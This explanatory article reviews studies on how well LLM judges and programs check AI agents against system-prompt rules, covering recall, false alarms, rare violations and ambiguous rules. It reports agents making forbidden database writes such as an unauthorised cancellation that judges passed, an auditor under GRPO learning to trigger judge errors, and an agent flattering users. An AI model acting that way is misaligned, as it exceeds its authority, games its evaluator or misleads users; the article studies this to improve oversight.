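A program alone can check rules 1, 2a and 2b of the refund agent. It could also check rule 3 if customers confirmed refunds with a button. Without a button, a program can find the refund and its amount, but the judge must read the offer at step 6 and the reply at step 7 to decide whether the customer agreed to $42.50 on order 1182. For rule 4, the judge needs to see only the amounts that match no tool result. For rule 6, a program can count words first, so that the judge decides whether the customer is upset only when a message exceeds the limit. Rule 5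 needs the judge, but the judge needs only the agent's messages, since the tool results don't affect whether a comment is subjective.

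## How often are compliance verdicts right?

A judge has to check the rules that no program can. In studies from 2026, judges' recall ranged from 11% to 99% and their false-alarm rate from zero to 73%, partly because both the judges and the tests differed.

### Violations that judges miss

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated customer-service dialogues, 85 about airlines, 111 about healthcare and 122 about insurance. The dialogues contain messages but no tool calls. The agent works from a document with three kinds of guideline. Some apply throughout, such as showing empathy. Others set out the steps for one type of request, and the rest apply when a condition is met, such as transferring a customer who asks for a human.

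To create violations, Yang and colleagues replaced 30% of the steps with incompatible versions, and about half the time they also replaced one conditional guideline. The agent followed the altered document, while the judge received the original. Dialogues average 16.6 agent turns, 3.7 of which contain a violation. For every turn, the judge had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent broke it. The ranges below cover the three domains.

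| Judge | Violating turns flagged | Compliant turns right | Dialogues with every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| GLM-5 | 86–92% | 79–86% | 31–33% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

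The figures in the last column are low because small error rates add up over a dialogue. In healthcare, GPT-5 was right on 93% of compliant turns and 78% of violating ones. If its mistakes were independent, it would get about 14% of dialogues entirely right. It got 28% entirely right, so its mistakes cluster in some dialogues.

A verdict on a compliant turn counts as right only if the judge also names the correct guideline, which makes GPT-5 look more prone to false alarms than it is. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand and found that 119 of the 208 on compliant turns came from choosing the wrong guideline. In one case, it matched the agent's goodbye after a transfer to the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls, but correctly reported no violation. If it correctly reported no violation in all 119 cases, its false-alarm rate would be 3 to 4%, about half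 of what the table suggests.

Choosing the wrong guideline is a bigger problem on violating turns, where it caused 180 of GPT-5's 256 errors. In these cases, the agent's behaviour resembled a different step of the procedure, so GPT-5 compared it with that step and found no violation. In another 41 cases, GPT-5 accepted a poor substitute for the required action, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a human. In 33, it overlooked evidence, such as a missing request to upload a document. Checking one named rule at a time should avoid some of the confusion between guidelines, though the judge would still have to determine whether that rule applied.

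These recall figures probably understate how well the judges would detect ordinary violations. The procedure for creating altered guidelines looked for ones whose violations a model judge had missed, so the benchmark favours violations that are hard for judges to detect. The same filter could also let in replies wrongly labelled as violations, because a judge will pass a reply that breaks no rule. A second model had to confirm that the agent's behaviour had changed, but a change in behaviour isn't always a violation.

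Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 at judging violating turns and whole dialogues in all three domains, including two that were not in its training data. Gemini 3 Pro still did better in healthcare and insurance. But the same procedure generated the training and test examples, so the fine-tuned model may have partly learned what inserted faults look like.

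### Forbidden writes on τ²-bench

Im studied violations that agents committed on their own rather than deliberately inserted ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks in 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1 mini then judged each transcript twice, giving the whole run a single pass or fail each time. Its two verdicts matched in 98.2% of runs, but this repeatability did not make them accurate, since it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's outcome scoring had failed.

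In 11 of the 120 runs that Im and a colleague labelled, the agent made a forbidden write, which is a change to the database when it should have left it alone. In one such run, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

Im compared three judge models on these 120 runs, giving them full transcripts with or without the policy document. The "wrong database decisions" below include forbidden writes, missing writes and writes with the wrong content or timing. A run was fully correct if it had no wrong database decisions, handled the task properly and complied with the policy.

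| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong database decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Outcome scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

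Adding the policy to the prompt made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also marked 73% of the fully correct runs as failures. It became stricter about everything without getting better at telling good runs from bad ones.

The boundary evaluator is a short program that compares whether the task called for a database write with whether one happened. It passes the run if they match and fails it otherwise. It doesn't check whether a write's content was correct, which is why it missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected write wrongly or at the wrong time.

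The program's perfect score on forbidden writes is unsurprising, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the write was unexpected as well as wrong, and the program detects unexpected writes. It is more useful to know that the judges passed most of these runs, even though each one contained a tool call that broke the policy by changing a customer's booking or order.

A deployed service couldn't run the boundary evaluator as it stands, because it takes the first of its two facts from the benchmark's answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify, for each type of request, whether to expect a write. This wouldn't be enough for cancellations, because the same request may be allowed for one ticket and forbidden for another. Somebody would have to encode the policy's conditions, and the result would be an ordinary deterministic check.

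### The "always compliant" baseline

Im's annotators also labelled each run for policy compliance, and the evaluators did worse on these labels. Calling every run compliant would match the labels on an estimated 68.8% of runs, and no evaluator did better. GPT-4.1 mini matched them on about 67%, with or without the policy, outcome scoring matched on 65%, and the boundary evaluator matched on 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol matched on 60% without the policy and 46% with it.

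Always answering "compliant" does well only because most runs complied. Its recall is zero, so it would be useless as a checker. Im also asked the judges for one verdict on the whole run rather than one on each rule, so the result doesn't show how well a rule-by-rule checker such as AgentPex would do.

The two annotators had trouble with compliance themselves.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
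|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the task correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Was the decision to write or not to write right? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? | 74% | 0.31 |

The compliance figures come from a second attempt at labelling. In the first, the annotators agreed on only 65% of runs, so they met and decided that a run complies if its final state does, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes along the way. This criterion seems to leave out most procedural violations. The annotators resolved their remaining disagreements in another meeting. An evaluator can hardly be expected to match labels that two people reading the same policy often disagreed about.

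### Compliant behaviour that judges flag

The judge in *PROBE* had the opposite problem. The agent being tested books flights under 20 policies. During training, programs checked 16 of them and the judge checked the other four, which seemed to need reading. Under those four, the agent must mention premium options, suggest a round trip, get explicit confirmation before changing anything, and keep internal pricing secret. The paper doesn't name the judge model.

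Two of the paper's authors labelled 208 cases of these four policies and disagreed on one. The judge's verdicts on the other 207 compared with their labels as follows.

| | Annotators saw a violation | Annotators saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge flagged none | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 38 of the 42 violations, a recall of 90%. It also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, a false-alarm rate of 73%, so only 38 of its 159 flags were correct, a precision of 24%. Cohen's kappa is 0.08, barely better than chance. The judge flagged 77% of all cases, and flagging the same share at random would have given a recall of about 77%. Before this comparison, the only evidence for the judge was that repeated calls gave the same label more than 90% of the time.

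All of the judge's flags on the confirmation policy were wrong. The policy applies only when the agent is about to change something, which this agent rarely did. In one evaluation it made 461 searches, six holds and three bookings. The right verdict was therefore usually "not applicable", but the judge's only options were "violation" and "no violation". It may have flagged violations because the customer had not confirmed anything, even though no confirmation was needed.

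False alarms can also depend on what else is in the judge's prompt. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether email assistants become less safe as they store more past correspondence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 855 pairs of replies, one written with access to this memory and one without, and a person labelled the same replies. The criteria were general, such as not leaking private information.

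| Replies | Recall | False-alarm rate | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 95% | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| With memory | 99% | 17% | 34% | 21% |

Memory did make the replies less safe, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured difference, from 11 percentage points to 20. Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat their measured rates as upper bounds. They argue that the errors don't grow with the amount of stored correspondence, so correcting them would not remove the upward trend.

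About half of the 159 disagreements between the judge and the human arose because the judge flagged normal office work. In 26, it treated a person's own data as someone else's. For example, it reported a leak when a university office told a student about the student's own graduation status. In 31, it cited information that the reply didn't contain. One reply discussed only a patient called Samantha, but the judge reported that the reply mentioned Thomas Davis, whose laboratory results were in the retrieved memory.

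### Training against a judge's mistakes

False alarms do more damage when a judge's verdicts are used as a reward, as they were in training *PROBE*'s auditor. More severe violations earned a larger reward, and a missing confirmation counted as critical. The training method, GRPO, has the auditor try several messages and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

As the auditor's training went on, the judge reported more missing confirmations, from 133 at one checkpoint to 302 at another. A program that checked for changes made without prior confirmation found none. The auditor had become better at producing conversations that the judge misread. Reports did not rise for auditors trained with a second method, DPO, which compares only the best and worst message in each group.

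The researchers then rescored everything using programs for all 20 policies. The best auditors exposed violations of 12 policies by the original count and 11 by the new one, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. However, this is a lenient threshold, since one violation in 50 conversations is enough to count a policy as exposed. The number of violations changed far more. The final GRPO auditor had 1,176 flagged violations per 100 conversations under the original scoring, while GRPO auditors scored only by programs had between 144 and 156. The program-only results come from a test at a single training step, so the comparison is rough, but a small correction couldn't explain so large a gap. The programs also make mistakes. For example, a text pattern for detecting mentions of premium options will miss an unusual phrasing.

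### Which rules are easier to judge

Accuracy varies widely between rules even with the same judge. In *PROBE*, precision was 65% on mentioning premium options, 18% on internal pricing, 12% on suggesting a round trip and zero on confirmation. For replies written with memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues give both precision and recall:

| Type of violation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 39% | 98% |
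| Acting beyond the agent's authority | 68% | 86% |
| Inappropriate tone or content | 80% | 75% |
| Contradicting established facts or policies | 80% | 83% |

To check a confidentiality rule, the judge has to track who owns each piece of information and who is receiving it, whereas to check for inappropriate tone it needs little more than the reply itself.

Rules about the form of a single answer seem to be among the easiest to judge. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints that real users had given to chatbots, such as not using any pronouns. For 500 pairs of a constraint and a task, they told Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 to write one answer that kept the constraint and one that broke it. Four judges caught 98 to 99% of the violations and wrongly flagged between 9% (GLM-4.7) and 15% (Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct) of the compliant answers.

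Several features made this test easy. A model told to break a constraint usually does so blatantly. Canaverde and colleagues also removed subjective constraints, such as "Write a creative response", by keeping only those on which three judges agreed for at least 70% of tasks. Those three judges, GLM-4.7, GPT-oss-120B and the same Qwen model, were also among the judges tested. However, some apparent false alarms may be correct verdicts, because a model told to keep a constraint sometimes fails to, and the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

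Long runs are harder to judge when a verdict depends on everything the agent did. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with the majority view of three annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The table gives raw agreement.

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files, and only those? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
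| Did it change the computing environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it use excessive resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it carry out the task? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

For the first question, the judge has a list of files and can look for each one in the log. For the last, it has to follow all the agent's actions and decide whether they produce the requested result, and Do and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this. Some of the high agreement figures may overstate how well the judges detect faults. The agent used excessive resources in fewer than 20% of runs in all but one of the 30 combinations of agent, model and task type in the study's main experiments, so a judge that never flagged this fault could agree with people most of the time.

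### Why the results differ

The table below compares the main results. For Im, recall is the share of wrong database decisions that the judge marked as failures, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fully correct runs that it marked as failures.

| Test | Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQUOR | GPT-oss-120B | 99% | 12% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, with memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 17% |
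| CompliBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | At most 8–12% |
| CompliBench | GPT-5 | 78–84% | At most 7–8% |
| *PROBE* | Not named | 90% | 73% |
| Im, with policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 73% |
| Im, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 20% |
| Im, without policy | GPT-4.1 mini | 11% | 2% |

Some of the spread reflects how readily a judge flags anything. The two GPT-5.6 Sol rows come from the same model and runs, and adding the policy raised both recall and false alarms. Recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. Paired discrimination combines the two by subtracting a judge's flag rate on correct runs from its flag rate on the same runs with a fault inserted.

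Accuracy also depends on how the violations arose. In SEQUOR a model broke the constraint on purpose, and CompliBench searched for violations that a judge would miss. In Im's study the violations came from agents trying to help. A customer who gets a forbidden cancellation is pleased, so the transcript reads like a success.

The judges also answered different questions. SEQUOR's judges decided whether one answer satisfied one stated constraint, while Im's decided whether a whole run had gone well, which means a smooth conversation can outweigh a single bad tool call. But asking about one rule isn't enough to make verdicts reliable, because PROBE's judge did that and still flagged nearly everything.

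Missing evidence accounts for some false alarms. In part of the experiment, Im had a second model, also GPT-4.1 mini, check each database write before it happened. This verifier saw a digest that cut off each message after 800 characters. The agent was allowed to modify one retail order because it was pending, but the digest omitted that status, which appeared at character 950. The verifier rejected the modification five times, mostly because the conversation hadn't confirmed the status. In the retail domain, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters. More text doesn't help if the judge isn't checking for the fault. When Im gave the GPT-4.1 mini judge full transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden writes.

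Stronger models did better within most of these tests. GPT-5 flagged far more violating turns than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught over five times as many wrong decisions as GPT-4.1 mini. The newest models may do better still, but the GPT-5.6 Sol results suggest that a stronger model can also become much too strict when its prompt changes.

### When violations are rare

A developer who reads a checker's report mostly wants to know its precision, which depends on the judge and on how common violations are:

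precision = (recall × violation rate) / (recall × violation rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − violation rate))

If agents break a rule in 2% of the cases where it applies, most of the violations flagged by a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will be false alarms. Out of 10,000 such cases, 200 are violations, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 compliant cases. Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct.

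The next table gives the precision of a judge with 90% recall under other conditions.

| Violation rate | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 8% | 3% |
| 2% | 65% | 27% | 11% |
| 20% | 96% | 82% | 60% |

Precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to a deployed agent. Half of the answers in SEQUOR's test broke their constraint, so about 90% of GPT-oss-120B's flags were right. If 2% of answers broke it, about 15% of the same judge's flags would be right.

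When violations are frequent, by contrast, even a poor judge can have high precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule against text alongside a tool call in 128 of 140 runs, so a judge that wrongly flagged half of the compliant runs would still have a precision of about 95%. This may partly explain the clean result of AgentPex's small spot check.

A second judge can raise precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each have 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, their errors are independent, and the checker reports a violation only when both flag it. Recall falls to 81% and the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, so at a violation rate of 2%, precision rises from 27% to 87%. Running the same judge twice wouldn't achieve this, since a judge like Im's nearly always repeats its verdict.

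### When there are many rules

A low false-alarm rate per rule can still produce a high rate per run. If a judge wrongly flags each of n rules independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run that breaks no rules is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1%, a judge checking the refund agent's seven rules would raise a false alarm in about 7% of clean runs. With AgentPex's 104 airline rules, a checker that fails a run for any violation would fail about 65% of clean runs. To keep that share below 5%, the false-alarm rate per rule would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. None of the judges in these studies comes close to that rate on compliant cases in general.

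The calculation assumes that the judge could raise a false alarm on any of the 104 rules in every run. If only 30 rules apply and the judge correctly sets aside the rest, the share falls to 26%. PROBE's confirmation policy shows that a judge can't always be trusted to set aside rules that don't apply.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they all fall on the same few confusing conversations, far fewer than 65% of clean runs will contain a false alarm, though the average stays at about one per run. Mistakes can also concentrate in a few rules. Detecting this requires counting flags separately for each rule, because a single pass or fail for the run would hide it.

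This problem most affects the share of runs with at least one violation, a figure that studies often quote. AgentPex's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably reliable, because it comes almost entirely from violations of the rule against text alongside a tool call. A similar figure based on many rarely broken rules could consist mostly of false alarms.

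## What happens when a rule is ambiguous?

A verdict can be right or wrong only if the rule has a settled meaning. Im's two annotators disagreed about compliance in a quarter of runs, possibly often because they interpreted the same sentence differently. Comparing the extracted list with the prompt reveals conditions lost in extraction, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the prompt itself.

### Five kinds of unclear rule

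Even the refund agent's short prompt leaves many points unclear. The example of conflicting rules requires adding one sentence to the prompt, which a longer version might well contain.

| Kind | Sentence in the prompt | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague word | Be concise unless the customer is upset | How many words are concise, and how annoyed a customer must be to count as upset |
| Unclear scope | Use the calculator for all arithmetic | Whether counting the days until the money arrives is arithmetic |
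| Missing exception | Verify the customer's identity before changing an order | Whether a customer who passed the check an hour ago must repeat it |
| Conflicting rules | Make no subjective comments; show empathy to upset customers | Whether "that must be frustrating" is forbidden or required |
| Binding or advice | Use the calculator for all arithmetic | Whether skipping it for an easy sum breaks a rule or ignores a tip |

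*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several distinct meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Verify" is ambiguous because it could mean matching an account or checking a code sent to the customer's phone, and a definition settles which is meant. "Upset" is vague, and a definition such as "has complained angrily" only replaces one set of borderline cases with another.

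Long prompts contain rules that interfere with each other. *Arbiter* (2026), a framework that uses several language models to look for such interference, produced 152 findings in the system prompts of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Those findings include other faults, but a closer analysis of one company's prompt includes 21 hand-labelled interference patterns.

Conflicts between rules also distort scores. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately creates such conflicts by having a model write up to four constraints that are incompatible with the original and with each other. When four are added, an agent can satisfy at most one of the five, so a checker that judged each constraint separately would report at least four failures whatever the agent did.

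### One run, two verdicts

Suppose the refund agent handles a simpler request:

1. A calm customer asks for a refund of the $18.50 mug from order 1182 to their card, and gives the email address and postcode on the account.
2. The agent calls find_customer, which returns a matching account.
3. The agent calls get_order, which shows the mug at $18.50, paid by card.
4. The agent calls issue_refund for $18.50.
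5. The agent tells the customer when the money will arrive.

Only the third rule, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a refund, is ambiguous. The run passes if an explicit request counts as confirmation, since the customer named the item, the amount and the card. If confirmation means agreeing to something the agent has proposed, the run fails, because the agent never proposed the refund.

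A developer who wants to avoid pointless questions would choose the first reading, while one who wants to avoid surprises, such as a return fee the customer doesn't know about, would choose the second. The trace doesn't show which reading is correct, so neither a better judge nor a code check would help. A program that looks for a customer message between the offer and the refund would mark this run as a failure, but only because its programmer had already chosen the second reading.

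### Three judges and one specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often capable judges disagreed over OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in general. The Model Spec is broader than a system prompt for one agent and contains many principles that a shop's refund agent would never need.

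The researchers generated requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Five OpenAI models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole specification and labelled the answers compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42. The judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests, since the researchers designed the test requests to be hard.

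Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm and the model gave a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the answer because it was educational, while o3 failed it for lacking the disclaimer that the specification requires for financial advice. The dispute is over whether a teaching example counts as financial advice.

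The study also suggests a way to find conflicting rules. In scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, the majority of judges flagged all five as non-compliant 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. If very different answers to the same request all fail, the rules may leave no way to comply. A developer could test a system prompt for this by checking whether two opposite responses to the same customer both break its rules.

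### Return policies with several defensible answers

Agents have to interpret unclear rules too. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Amazon's published return policy. Under one clause, customers can return most products in "original or unused condition", but the policy doesn't define the phrase. Another clause calls for attached tags, intact seals and the original packaging, but doesn't specify whether one missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund. Each of the 40 tasks depends on at least one such clause and has at least two defensible outcomes. Pairing each task with ten customer personalities gives 400 scenarios.

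Four agents (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) all reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because the same agent often reached different outcomes when a scenario was repeated. In repeated runs of 98 scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-5 did so 34.2% of the time. The simulated customer also varied between runs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched each other 21.1% of the time, which is less often than either matched itself, so the models differ by more than this randomness. Isolating the effect of the wording would require the same agents' agreement rate under a clear policy.

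The evidence from humans is more direct, but it comes from only two people and ten tasks. They saw only the policy and those tasks, and they disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

Tone instructions affected how the agents resolved the unclear clauses. With all four models, agents told to be direct refused the most refunds and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. A checker that extracts the tone instruction and the refund rule as separate items will miss this connection.

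### Rules about manner

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper released in September 2026, audited a deployed agent against its own system prompt. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, guided 185 young adults through up to four sessions of reflection on their careers. There were two studies, each with its own prompt. Two people coded a sample of messages for moves such as praise, advice and challenge. The researchers then tested language models against these labels and used the best ones to code all 17,930 messages. In the second and larger study, the results were:

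| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Kept to the limit in 72% of replies |
| Follow the scripted ending | Did so in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything | Praised or reassured in 51.7% of replies |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of replies |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent largely followed rules that can be checked by counting and ignored those about manner. It also broke some of the countable rules, though such failures are easy to detect. The first study's prompt required one question at a time, but 39% of replies called for two or more answers. The prompt also required at least 15 user responses per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number.

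The result on challenges is convincing. The first study's prompt never asked for them, and the rate there was 1.1%, so the instruction seems to have had no effect, although the participants also changed between the studies. Challenges were also hard to score. A doubt counted only if the agent raised it rather than the user, and the two coders reached a kappa of 0.34. Kappa was low partly because challenges were rare, which lowers it even when raters mostly agree.

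The result on praise is more debatable. The coders recognised praise fairly reliably (kappa 0.72), but the prompt sets no limit on it. The agent praised about half of what users wrote, so it complied with a literal reading of the rule against validating everything. Nepal and colleagues argue that the praise was automatic, since its rate hardly depended on what the user had written. The rate stayed between 48% and 57% for most kinds of message and rose to 67% after a user committed to a plan. About 40% of the praise consisted of brief openers such as "Great", and without those the rate falls to about a third.

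Obeying the prompt wasn't always good for users either. The prompt told the agent to get a decision in each session, and the users it pressed most often were more doubtful about their careers at the end. The pressing may not have caused the doubt, because the agent also pressed undecided users more.

### Scoring a text by how far people disagree

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA, which scores a rule by how far people disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who answers yes and then no counts as 1, no and then yes counts as 0, and the same answer to both counts as 0.5. If p is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

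4 × p × (1 − p)

This is 0 if everybody gives the same clear answer and 1 if opinion splits evenly. The rule's score is the average over all the cases. Suppose ten people apply the refund agent's confirmation rule to three cases:

| Case | Would permit the refund | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The customer answers "yes" to the stated amount | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| The customer answers with a thumbs-up | 8 of 10 | 0.64 |
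| The customer named the amount at the start and the agent never asked | 5 of 10 | 1 |

The score is 1.64 / 3, or about 0.55. If the developer changes the rule to require a reply after the agent states the amount, all ten people should judge the third case prohibited. The score then falls to 0.21, with people still disagreeing about the thumbs-up.

The scores are comparable only when the raters and cases are the same. The choice of cases also matters because when a rule has no bearing on a case, everybody may answer no to both questions, which makes p equal to 0.5 and the disagreement 1. For a compliance checker, such a case is "not applicable" and should be left out of the calculation.

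Recruiting raters for every rule would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate raters with different backgrounds. They tested this on 20 university speech policies, each rated by 30 American adults. The simulated and human rankings of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48 (1 would be the same order), though the test covered only one subject area. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked worse. On a set of policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in practice, direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. A developer looking for unclear rules should therefore give a model concrete runs to judge, rather than ask it whether a rule is clear.

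### What a single verdict hides

A checker that reports "fail" for the one-mug run has applied one reading of "confirmation" without showing that others were possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. They accept that people and institutions also settle on single readings, and that a model often has to do so to be useful. But a model applies its reading to a huge number of cases, people tend to take its confident answer as final, and there is usually no one to appeal to.

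Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object to treating disagreement between judges as noise. Their example is *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), in which five open models judged chatbot conversations against 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the principles, and in over 85% for the principle that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. He, Nadeem and colleagues look for ways to reduce such disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and that unanimous judges would only conceal this.

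The objection is stronger for contested public concepts than for a shop's refund rules, because the shop's developer can decide what counts as confirmation, while nobody has the authority to decide what benefits humanity. Until the developer decides, however, an unqualified "fail" presents the judge's guess as the shop's policy.

### Correct arithmetic without the calculator

In the run with the broken mugs, the agent got the right total without using the calculator. Whether this is a defect depends partly on whether the calculator rule was binding, which the prompt doesn't make explicit.

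The agent arguably served the rule's purpose, since the developer presumably wanted correct totals and the customer got one without an extra tool call. Companies often want this kind of judgement from their staff. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave people and models business situations where a company rule fitted badly, and asked whether to comply, deviate or refer the decision to a superior. Without added pressure, people complied in 71.8% of cases and deviated in 10.9%. When the scenario added a reason to deviate, such as a superior's private instruction, compliance fell to between 42% and 52%. These results show that people don't treat every rule as absolute, but the scenarios were dilemmas with something at stake, so they don't show how people would judge an agent that skipped the calculator.

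There is also a practical argument. A report full of harmless breaches makes the serious ones harder to find.

However, a rule about method protects against errors in future runs. An agent that adds two prices correctly without the calculator may get the total of nine wrong. A calculator call also leaves a record, so a program can check the amount without a judge. And the developer can't easily predict which other rules the agent will treat as optional. In Kawarada and colleagues' test without added pressure, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss mostly complied, while Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76% of cases.

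Treating any correct total as compliance, as the defence from purpose does, would also make the rule redundant, because outcome scoring already checks the total. The word "all" makes the literal reading the better one here, so the checker should record a violation. The developer should decide how much that violation matters by setting a severity for the rule. If the prompt had said "prefer the calculator", the checker could still count the times the agent didn't use it, but shouldn't call them violations.

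### Remedies

The developer has five options, which lead to different reports on the one-mug run.

| Remedy | Applied to the confirmation rule | Report on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rule | "State the amount and wait for the customer to agree before a refund" | None for this run; later runs like it fail |
| Ask the author | The developer decides that a request naming the item and amount is enough | Pass |
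| Mark priorities | Nothing to mark, since no rules conflict | Still unsettled |
| Report "undetermined" | No change | Undetermined |
| Report the spread of readings | No change | Pass on one reading, fail on the other |

Of the ways to handle an ambiguous rule, rewriting it has the most evidence. In a study by He and colleagues, a model revised five principles that had produced different verdicts under twelve ways of reading, most of them adapted from the rules courts use to interpret statutes. The study measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. Entropy fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1 for all five principles. But all twelve readings came from one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Rewriting can also make a rule clearer by changing what it requires. A duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a ban on promoting or condoning it,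 which a response that never mentions torture would satisfy. Still, most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial shift in meaning.

Clearer wording can help the agent as well. When Borkakoty and colleagues added clarifications to the return policy, a GPT-5.4 judge rated the agents' policy adherence an average of 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. Forcing the outcome with a hard rule worked less well. The judge's scale is not very reliable, since human annotators gave the same rating only 23% of the time.

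A measurable rule can also miss the purpose of the original. Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. An agent could obey this and still flatter the user in most of its replies. They haven't tested the new wording, and they claim only that violations will be noticed, not that agents will follow it better. A developer also can't fairly apply a rewritten rule to old traces, because the agent never received it.

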